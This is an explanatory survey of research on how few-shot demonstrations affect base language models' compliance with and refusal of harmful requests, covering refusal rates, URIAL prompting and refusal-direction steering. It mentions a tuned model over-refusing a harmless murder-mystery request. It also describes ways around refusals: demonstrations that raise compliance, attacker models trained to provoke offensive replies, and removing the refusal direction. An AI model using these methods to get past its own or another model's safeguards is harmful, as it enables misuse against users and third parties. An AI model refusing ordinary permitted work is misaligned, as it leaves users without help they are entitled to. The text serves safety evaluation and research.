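# Few-shot demonstrations and harmful requests in base language models

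## What is a base model, and what do demonstrations do to it?

A base model is a large language model that has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to answer users. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude started as base models, which their developers then trained further. Some developers also publish base models, such as Meta's Llama 2, which appears in many of the experiments below. A base model often fails to answer a plain question. If the prompt first shows a few other questions with their answers, the same model will usually behave like an assistant, even though its weights haven't changed. The content of those examples also affects whether it helps with a harmful request or refuses. Safety researchers study this effect because a published base model has had no refusal training, and its reply to a bare question is a poor guide to what a user could get out of it.

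### From pretraining to an assistant

In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Nothing in this procedure requires a question to be followed by an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

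OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, into InstructGPT in three steps. First, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the data consist of instructions with answers. Next, labelers ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. In 2022, then, examples in the prompt provided some of the benefit of tuning, but much less than all of it.

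A base model trained in this way is called a tuned model. Safety tuning can use the same methods with different targets, so that the model also learns to decline harmful requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) states the goal in what became the usual terms, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It counts politely refusing to help with a dangerous act as part of being harmless. Pretraining still comes first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models describes pretraining followed by substantial further training to turn the model into an assistant with particular values.

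Developers can also train a model to follow instructions without training it to refuse. The result is a helpful-only model, which follows even harmful instructions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that such models have a legitimate use in measuring dangerous capabilities, because evaluators get few answers from a model that refuses their questions. They are also a useful comparison for studying base models, which have not been trained either to follow instructions or to refuse.

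### What a base model does with a bare question

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four things a base model tends to do when it gets only a question: repeat the question, make up more questions, add context around the question as if it were the opening of a longer piece, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer.

A base model's output can look odd because it continues a prompt as a web page might. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, gave DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model Gopher the question "What am I thinking?" three times. It produced a first-person account of lying awake on a Friday night, then what resembled a blog post about films to see, then a series of further questions. All three are reasonable guesses about a web page that contains those words. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gives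 the same explanation for the invented questions: many pages list related questions without answers, so a model trained on such pages follows a question with related ones.

With no surrounding text, a harmless request such as "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" could be the title of a forum post, and the next sentence might explain whose tablecloth it was and what happened at dinner. It could also be one line in a list of household questions, and the next line may well be about red wine on a carpet.

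Putting the question in a template, with a label such as "Query" before it and "Answer" after it, makes an answer more likely, because text that follows the label "Answer" is usually an answer. But the template doesn't indicate how long or careful the answer should be, or where it should stop, so a base model may well answer in four words and then write the next query itself.

A demonstration, also called a shot, is an example request with its answer, placed in the prompt before the real request. Suppose the prompt contains two demonstrations, one on how to sharpen a kitchen knife and one on why onions make the eyes water, each with a clear one-paragraph answer. The prompt now reads like a page of household questions with clear one-paragraph answers, so the most likely continuation after the wax question is another such answer. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

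| Prompt | Repeats the question | Invents more questions | Adds context | Answers poorly | Answers well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 10% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Template | 3% | 12% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Template and two demonstrations | 1% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 75% |

Measured results follow the same order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, used GPT-4o to grade the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which scored 1.61 out of 5 on bare questions. A template raised the score to 2.68. Three demonstrations without the template raised it to 4.36, and adding the template to them brought no further gain (4.29). Using a larger model helped much less than adding demonstrations. The 70-billion-parameter version scored only 1.89 on bare questions, and on the average of all the grades, the small model's worst result with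 demonstrations beat the large model's best result without them. The larger model surely had more knowledge to draw on, but a bare question gives no sign that the next text should be an answer.

### The few-shot prompt, written out

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, give a compact definition. Take k pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each xᵢ is a request and yᵢ its answer. Join them into one string:

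D = x₁ ⊕ y₁ · x₂ ⊕ y₂ · … · xₖ ⊕ yₖ

The sign ⊕ joins a request to its answer, and the dot joins one pair to the next. We then append the new request, q, and whatever the model writes after the string D · q is its answer. In the tablecloth example, k is 2, x₁ is the question about the knife, and q is the question about wax.

The model with weights θ assigns an answer a the probability p_θ(a | q) when it sees only the request q, and p_θ(a | D · q) when the demonstrations D come first. Few-shot prompting leaves θ unchanged, unlike tuning, which replaces it with other weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, called the effect in-context learning and named the settings by the number of demonstrations, k: zero-shot for none, one-shot for one, and few-shot for more. Its few-shot experiments typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as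 many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. In-context alignment applies the same method more broadly. The pairs need not share a task, such as translation, but in each one someone asks and an assistant answers.

It is still unsettled whether the model learns anything from the pairs or only recognises a kind of text that it met in pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left this open, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists several rival accounts, among them Bayesian inference and a hidden form of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts weights in training). The Bayesian account is the easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that, before any demonstration, the model gives a 2% probability (the prior) to the hypothesis that the text is a page of helpful answers, and that each demonstration is 20 times more likely on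 such a page than elsewhere. The odds start at 2 to 98, and the probability rises to about 29% after one demonstration and about 89% after two. These figures are invented too, but they show how a very short prompt could have a large effect on a model that already gives some probability to that kind of page, and why it would have little effect on a model whose prior was close to zero.

### Why this matters for harmful requests

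A base model may comply with a harmful request by giving the requested help, refuse it, or do neither, in one of the ways that Lin and colleagues list. If the model responds with a page of invented questions, for example, a grader who looks only for harmful content will mark the reply as safe, even though the model hasn't refused.

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a base model with no demonstrations, and 80 replies are irrelevant, 14 comply and 6 refuse. The compliance rate is 14%, which sounds fairly reassuring. Yet of the 20 replies that dealt with the request at all, 70% complied. If a better prompt got the model to deal with 95 of the 100 requests, and the proportion held, compliance would rise to about 67%, with no change in the model's tendency to refuse. (The proportion might not hold, of course. The 20 requests that got a real reply the first time may not be typical.)

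There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Besides helpfulness, Huang and colleagues graded the Llama 2 base models for safety on 100 test requests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.12 out of 5 with bare questions and 1.47 with the template, and the two larger models' scores also dropped. The template's pair of labels doesn't encourage harm, so the most likely explanation is that the bare questions had drawn many useless replies, which the grader counted as fairly safe.

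Wang and colleagues reject the common assumption that a base model's weakness at following instructions protects against misuse, because a prompt can supply the missing skill. They also argue that counting refusals is the wrong way to evaluate such models, and that graders must judge how relevant and informative each reply is.

Demonstrations can also convey an attitude along with the format. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the three demonstrations raised the small model's safety score to 4.17, well above where it began. They came from URIAL, a method with a fixed set of demonstrations, one of which answers a morally dubious request by redirecting it. The score alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the attitude.

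Inability to follow instructions only partly explains why base models show low compliance with harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some base models, after instruction tuning on only harmless mathematics, followed instructions on other topics but still often refused harmful ones. Those refusals presumably came from pretraining. A test without demonstrations can therefore understate what a base model would provide, but the size of the gap will differ from model to model.

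### From slanted answers to retrieved demonstrations

The first sign that examples could change a base model's stance as well as its format came within months of GPT-3's release. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3 a series of questions about a conspiracy theory. Without examples, its answers were neutral and mostly factual. When the prompt began with three slanted question-and-answer pairs, its answers to the same questions supported the theory. The researchers had needed 10 to 12 hours of training to get slanted text from GPT-2, the previous model. The evidence consists of sample outputs from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so it shows that the shift can happen, but not how often. It also concerns slant rather than compliance with harmful requests.

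In 2021 two laboratories used the same method to build general assistants. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, started their base models' prompts with 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. This fits the idea that a prompt selects a kind of text, since text featuring a polite and conscientious assistant is unlikely to continue with the assistant helping with something dangerous. The prompt worked best with large models and tended to make small ones worse at other tasks.

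DeepMind's version was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, the base model from the "What am I thinking?" example with a hand-written prompt in front. The prompt described Gopher's role and began a conversation with a fictional user, in which Gopher avoided offensive language and could opt out of certain questions. Rae and colleagues compared this prompted model with a copy of Gopher that they had tuned on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and given the same prompt. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred each model half the time. The tuning data were conversations filtered from web text, without the ranked answers used to train InstructGPT, so the result shows only that this sort of tuning added little to a good prompt.

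A polite prompt did not guarantee polite replies. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had another copy of Gopher write half a million questions for the chatbot, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive. When they trained the question writer to provoke such replies, the rate passed 40%. Any single failure rate for a prompted model can therefore mislead, because the rate depends heavily on who is asking the questions.

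These prompts were the same for every user. Han instead used a search program to pick the demonstrations most similar to each request from 9,716 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 judged comparisons against text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model won 11.4% of them when given only the request, 62.9% with randomly chosen demonstrations, and 78.4% with an average of 9.4 retrieved demonstrations. Meta's tuned version of the same model won 84.1%. Most of the base model's gain came from having examples at all, and the rest from having relevant ones.

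In Han's test, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied when asked to insult the user with swear words. Of the five most similar examples that the search had found, two contained refusals and three contained ordinary answers. Han conjectured, from a few samples of this one request, that the mixture in the prompt had produced the mixture in the replies. Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues went back from the search to a fixed prompt, with a short set of rules and three carefully written demonstrations. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both then used this method, called URIAL, as a baseline.

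## How do base models respond to harmful requests without demonstrations?

Many base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests without any demonstrations. Few researchers expected this, since the usual view was that models learn to refuse only during tuning. Judging whether demonstrations made a base model safer or less safe requires knowing its refusal rate without them. That rate ranges from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the text around the request and how refusals are counted.

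### The 2024 test of three base models

In a 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta (B stands for billions of parameters). They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and always took the most probable next token, so each request had one fixed answer. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their tuned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

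The team put each request in a template that marked where the user's turn ended and the assistant's began. The Qwen base model worked with its chat version's template. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given Google's template, so the team changed the template slightly. For LLaMA 1, they used plain "user" and "assistant" labels. Vicuna, the tuned version of LLaMA 1, normally also gets an opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant. The team left this out for the base model so that in-context learning wouldn't influence the responses.

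The 48% figure comes from counting opening phrases, so it doesn't show what the other 52% of replies contained. Some presumably gave help, others were irrelevant, and some may have been refusals in unusual words, which the team expected to miss. The team also warned against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. Qi and colleagues already had data showing such refusals in the Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B base models, and the team credited them in a note added to the post. The newer part of the team's work was trying to find what produces the refusals inside the model.

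### Does tuning create refusal or strengthen it?

Each layer of a model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kissane and colleagues averaged the activations for 32 harmful requests and for 32 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Earlier in 2024, Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding this direction to a tuned model's activations makes the model refuse, and that removing it stops the refusals. Changing activations in this way is called steering.

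When Kissane and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations of Qwen and Gemma base models, the models refused over 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. This worked whether the direction came from the base model or its tuned version. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that in these two families, tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

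LLaMA 1 was a partial exception. Adding a refusal direction could still make the base model refuse, but removing one did not stop its refusals. Removing the direction found in Vicuna stopped Vicuna from refusing, but removing the one found in LLaMA 1 did not. In this family, tuning seems to have added something new to how the model refuses.

Later measurements make LLaMA 1 look less like the exception. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from base model to tuned model. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of 100 harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. For Gemma 2 9B, one of the models from the 2024 post, the corresponding refusal rates were 0% and 87%. The paper also reports poor transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but those figures are less clear. Removing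 the base model's direction cut the tuned model's refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing its own. This seems to partly support the 2024 account, at least for this one very small model.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the two directions in Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. This was about twice what a matched random comparison would give, and it did not grow over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints in the study. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a weak forerunner in the base model and a mostly new mechanism after tuning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tuned three other base models with three different methods, and the refusal direction moved away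 from the base model's every time.

These results are compatible. Adding a tuned model's direction to a base model shows that the base model can be made to refuse, but not that it normally refuses by the same means. The stricter removal tests clearly support reinforcement in only some models. Either way, the base models did refuse before tuning. In the Bayesian terms used earlier for helpful answers, refusal often has a prior well above zero, and if that account is right, a few demonstrations could substantially raise or lower the probability of refusal.

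### Where the refusals might come from

ChatGPT is a likely source of base models' refusals. After its release in November 2022, people posted its answers across the web, including refusals, and a model trained on later web pages would have learned to continue a harmful request with a refusal. Google and Alibaba trained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 after that date, and many of those models' refusals read much like a chatbot's.

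Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 to check whether base models' refusals come from ChatGPT text in their training data. All of LLaMA 1's web text dates from before November 2022, and its other sources, such as books and code, were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralising ones. When the team steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction, it often declined by saying that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it, which they called an incompetent refusal. So a base model can refuse without training on any ChatGPT text, though such text may well explain the fluent, chatbot-like style of newer models. The comparison is a little shaky because LLaMA 1 was weak in general and sometimes just repeated the request.

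Olmo 3's developers published its training data, so researchers can check whether it contains refusals. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 documents from the main pretraining data and a later stage, each with a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". This shows that the text is there, but not how much of the model's refusing it causes. Finding that out would require removing the documents and training the model again. The team ran experiments of that kind on reasoning, and showed that editing the training data could make an arbitrary word trigger step-by-step solutions, but they didn't run them on refusals.

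Commenters on the 2024 post raised a second possibility, that these "base" models had never been trained on plain web text. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next version, describes pretraining data that included text written by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google had filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe text. Filtering can raise the share of refusals by removing answers to harmful questions. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 pages contain a harmful question, and that 700 of them answer it and 300 decline. If a filter deletes 600 of the answers, refusals rise from 30% of the replies to 75%. One commenter guessed that filtering was the main cause, then withdrew the comment after reconsidering LLaMA 1. The commenter still found it plausible that filtering and ChatGPT text together make newer base models refuse more eloquently.

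The third explanation does not depend on special training data. Assistants, both real and fictional, sometimes refuse requests, especially harmful ones. A template that labels the next speaker "assistant" therefore makes a refusal more likely, while a label for a less scrupulous character presumably would not.

The best evidence comes from a small test described in another comment. Pythia 12B is a base model trained on the Pile, a public dataset compiled before ChatGPT existed. With plain "user" and "assistant" labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the prompt began with Vicuna's description of the assistant, the model refused 100%. That description calls the assistant helpful, detailed and polite, but doesn't mention refusing requests. The polite prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 had a similar effect.

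Still, many of Pythia's refusals were incompetent, and counting opening phrases can't distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that claims it can't do anything. Running the same test on harmless requests would have helped to tell them apart. The assistant role is probably enough to explain why old and weak base models refuse at all, but it seems less likely to explain the very high refusal rates that some newer base models reach under ordinary conditions.

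### Newer models, and a wider spread

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their tuned versions on 200 direct requests from another test set, GuidedBench. The table shows the results alongside the others.

| Base model | Harmful requests | Base version refused | Tuned version refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 100, JailbreakBench | 48% | 90% | Kissane and colleagues |
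| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200, GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 8B | 200, GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 200, GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% | Peng and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B | 200, XSTest | 56.3% | – | Wang, Dravid and colleagues |

The Qwen3.5 base model refused so often that tuning could hardly raise its refusal rate. Mistral's Ministral refused fewer than a third of the same requests. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers now build some safety into pretraining, by filtering data or adding examples written for the purpose, but they didn't test this.

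Even a single base model doesn't have one fixed refusal rate. Two studies report rates of 21% and 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and with samples of 100 and 200 requests, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The studies used different requests, which may have differed in how plainly harmful they were. The 21% comes from a prompt with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, with refusals identified by a list of opening phrases. That list includes "I don't", which would also catch an incompetent refusal. Peng and colleagues don't state their template or counting rule alongside their figures, so the gap can't be traced to one cause.

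The Olmo 3 result is the most informative of these because Wang, Dravid and colleagues used a classifier that judged refusal and harm separately. They sampled eight replies to each of 200 unsafe prompts. The base model refused 56.3% of the time, gave a harmful reply 27.3% of the time, and did neither about 16% of the time. Counting every reply without a refusal as compliance would have given a compliance rate of about 44%. Even 27.3% is somewhat high, because the classifier also marked some replies as harmful that only began to help or repeated the request. The model refused just 5.5% of 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, so it wasn't merely reacting to alarming words. However, fixing the first few tokens of the reply could greatly raise or lower the refusal rate.

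Nguyen and colleagues measured harmful answers directly, using prompts that people had mostly rewritten to get around refusals. On one set of 420 prompts, the Gemma 2 9B base model gave harmful answers to 72.1%, Llama 3.1 8B to 65.5% and Qwen3 8B to 33.3%. These rates can't be compared with those for direct requests, but their order suggests a similar pattern, since a Qwen base model was again the least likely to comply. Qwen3 8B also refused the most harmless prompts, at 17.2%, compared with 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma.

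At the low end, the base version of OLMo 2 1B refused few of the 60 harmful requests in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), while all four of its tuned checkpoints refused nearly all of them. But tuned models don't always refuse more than base models. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral's tuned 7B model (version 0.3) complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests, so it refused at most about 30%, far less than the Qwen3.5 base model. The test sets differ, but the gap is too large to be easily explained by the requests alone.

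### What the word "base" still means

Developers used to keep instruction data for tuning, but some now disclose that they also include it in pretraining, usually in a final stage called midtraining that uses a smaller, better selection of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes the midtraining mix in unusual detail. The mix has about 100 billion tokens, of which 5% come from FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.1% from examples the developers had assembled to tune an earlier model. Roughly another 8% is worked reasoning, much of it written by other models.

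The 1.1% amounts to 1.45 million documents, whereas InstructGPT's supervised tuning used about 13,000 prompts. The developers included this material to prepare the model for tuning. They replaced the chat template's special markers with blank lines, so the conversations appeared as ordinary text. A model trained on this material will naturally handle a bare question better than the 2023 base models Lin and colleagues described.

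Training on instruction data doesn't necessarily teach a base model to refuse. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that the midtraining data for OLMo 2 drew on 17 billion tokens of FLAN, but the 1B base model hardly refused anything. FLAN consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as classification and summarising, so it had little to teach refusal, though a model that small might also have failed to learn it. The content of the examples probably matters more than whether they are written as instructions.

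Other developers do similar things. NVIDIA has published a set of tuning-style examples meant for blending into pretraining data, and *dQwen3.5* (2026) used it that way. Alibaba's team had a tuned Qwen model write questions and answers from web pages to use as training data, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). *FineInstructions* (2026) is the extreme case. It pretrained models on instructions paired with answers, all in one simple template, and its larger dataset had about 300 billion tokens. The resulting models are base models by the usual definition because no tuning stage followed, but their training data was almost entirely demonstrations. Developers can also design pretraining for safety, which cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 44% to 11% in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

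The term "base model" still refers to a stage of development, but it no longer indicates what the model was trained on. The two meanings roughly coincided for LLaMA 1 and Pythia, but they clearly don't for Olmo 3, and outsiders can't tell for many models because the developers don't release the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this has misled researchers before. Some Qwen base models got better at mathematics even when their training rewarded answers at random, probably because their pretraining data included very similar problems. Many early studies of reinforcement learning had used those models, and nobody could prove what had caused the gains.

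Research on demonstrations is open to the same mistake. If a base model refuses 97.5% of harmful requests without demonstrations, refusal demonstrations can raise that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, and a study of that model alone might conclude that they have no effect. The same demonstrations could have a much larger effect on OLMo 2 1B, which refuses almost no harmful requests without them. A useful baseline has to use the same checkpoint, requests, template and counting rule as the test with demonstrations, and it has to count harmful answers separately from refusals. An average such as the 48% from 2024 is not a substitute for this baseline.

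## How does URIAL turn a base model into an assistant?

URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", puts the same written rules and three example conversations before every request. Lin and colleagues designed it after comparing tuned models with their base models token by token. The most likely token was usually the same in both versions of a model. Where they differed, the tuned model's token was often part of a greeting, a linking word or a safety warning. This suggested that a prompt showing the right style might achieve much of what tuning does.

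### Where base and tuned models choose different words

Lin and colleagues started with a tuned model's answer to a question, generated by always taking the most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. For a question q and an answer o₁, o₂, …, the base rank η of the token oₜ is its place when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable under the base model's distribution p_θ(· | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁). They called a position unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is above 3.

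One of the paper's examples is an answer about who created Superman. After naming the two creators, the tuned model called them American comic book "artists", a word to which it gave a probability of 48%. "Writers" would also have worked, and the base model gave it the highest probability, 58%. The position was marginal because the base model ranked "artists" third, at 13%.

Across 1,000 requests, the Llama 2 7B base model ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of 7B base and tuned models, only about 5% to 8% of positions were shifted, meaning that the tuned model's token was outside the base model's top three. Names and facts mostly fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot", and the differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens,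 the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

In the test behind the 77.7% figure, the base model was continuing the tuned model's text at every position. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the obvious thing to write. Without that text, the base model might have started with another question and never answered, so the figure doesn't mean that it would have written three quarters of the answer by itself. The test shows that a base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. This is encouraging for a prompting method, because a prompt only has to get the answer started.

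A count of tokens also treats them all as equally important. Many are almost forced, since any competent model that has written the first half of a surname will write the second half, but others strongly affect what follows. In a 300-token reply to a harmful request, an early "cannot" is only one token, but it may well determine whether the other 299 give help. The prompts also differed between the two models. The tuned model had its official template, with safety instructions where its developers recommended them, while the base model had a plain one. Some of the shift may therefore come from the instructions rather than from tuning.

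*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement with newer training methods, starting from Qwen3 8B, which may already have been tuned. Supervised tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, much as in the original study. Reinforcement learning left 95.1% unshifted and shifted only 0.2%, which were words like "count" and "sum". Yet reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the paper's own reasoning benchmark by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for supervised tuning. The share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning matters.

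### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2023, after turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 training examples. The hypothesis says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

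The superficial alignment hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes from pretraining, which the token comparison supports fairly well, at least for facts. The second, that tuning adds little except format, is harder to defend. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and found that scores in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising along a power law. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), style and format level off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continues to improve. In its own experiments with OLMo 2 1B, a little supervised tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then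 improved the reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. This could change which words the model preferred but not the processing in earlier layers. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 7B base model got 3.7% right and the chat model 23.0%. Retraining the last layer raised the base model's score to 14.0%, while URIAL raised it only to 4.9%. Across two model sizes, retraining the last layer recovered on average 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics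 and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

One sample answer shows a limit of the new last layer. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the model with that layer set out the steps about as neatly as the chat model did and got the three subtotals right. But it added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894, while the chat model gave the correct total, $694. In a token-by-token comparison, the two totals differ by only one digit.

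On direct harmful requests, however, neither the model with the new last layer nor the chat model gave any harmful answers. By this measure, declining a plainly harmful request is among the most superficial things that tuning teaches. If so, it should also be among the easiest to produce with a prompt.

### What the prompt contains

URIAL's prompt begins with a short block of rules, which Lin and colleagues adapted from the standard instructions for Llama 2's chat models. The rules introduce a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explain which headings mark the queries and answers. They describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and call for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone. They also forbid harmful content and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics.

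Three demonstrations follow. In one, the user makes a morally sensitive request, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests more constructive steps. In another, the assistant plays a detective and explains how to question a suspect without violating the suspect's rights. In the last, the user asks for common types of renewable energy.

"Restyled" in the method's name refers to the example answers. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people often disliked a base model's answers after an ordinary few-shot prompt, even when the answers were correct. A plain demonstration might answer the energy question with little more than "Solar energy, wind energy". URIAL's version opens with a greeting, lists five numbered entries, each with a label and an explanation, and ends with a summary and an offer of further help. The detective answer has the same structure. The refusal is also warm and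 fairly full, though a bare apology would have been enough to show that the assistant declines.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens (671 words), about a seventh the length of the prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021. Because URIAL's prompt never changes, a developer can process it once, store the result and reuse it for every request.

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three other ways to prompt a base model: a template alone, a fixed set of plain demonstrations, and a version of Han's retrieval method that uses a much larger collection (800,000 examples).

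### Helpfulness scores

The team tested these methods on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 requests that they assembled from existing test sets. GPT-4 graded the answers to the 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on several qualities. (The other 200 requests test safety, where URIAL also scored far above the other prompts.) The Llama 2 7B base model and its chat version scored as follows.

| Method | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Average words |
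|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 162 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 157 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 200 |
| Tuned model (Llama 2 chat) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 247 |

Plain demonstrations helped surprisingly little. They roughly halved the length of the answers and added no depth, presumably because the model copied their brevity. Retrieved examples did much better, but URIAL's three fixed examples, written in a good style, beat them on every quality. The style of the example answers seems to have mattered more for helpfulness than whether the examples resembled the request, though URIAL's written rules may explain part of its advantage.

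With stronger base models, URIAL outscored the official tuned versions more clearly. On Mistral 7B, it scored 4.57 for helpfulness and the tuned model scored 4.36. On Llama 2 70B, the scores were 4.72 and 4.50. When human annotators compared pairs of answers for Mistral, they called 71.1% of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL's answer in 20.0%, and preferred the tuned model's in 8.9%. The result for Llama 2 70B was similar.

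Excessive caution may explain part of the tuned models' disadvantage. When a user asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B chat refused and suggested a scavenger hunt instead, while the base model with URIAL listed ten ideas. This one example doesn't show how much such refusals lowered the average.

The grading is also open to some doubt, because Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their demonstrations partly on ChatGPT's habits, and a GPT-4 grader may well give higher scores for those habits in themselves. Human comparisons agree with the grades, but show a much smaller margin than "URIAL beats tuning" would suggest. Lin and colleagues said that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

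### A harder comparison with tuned models

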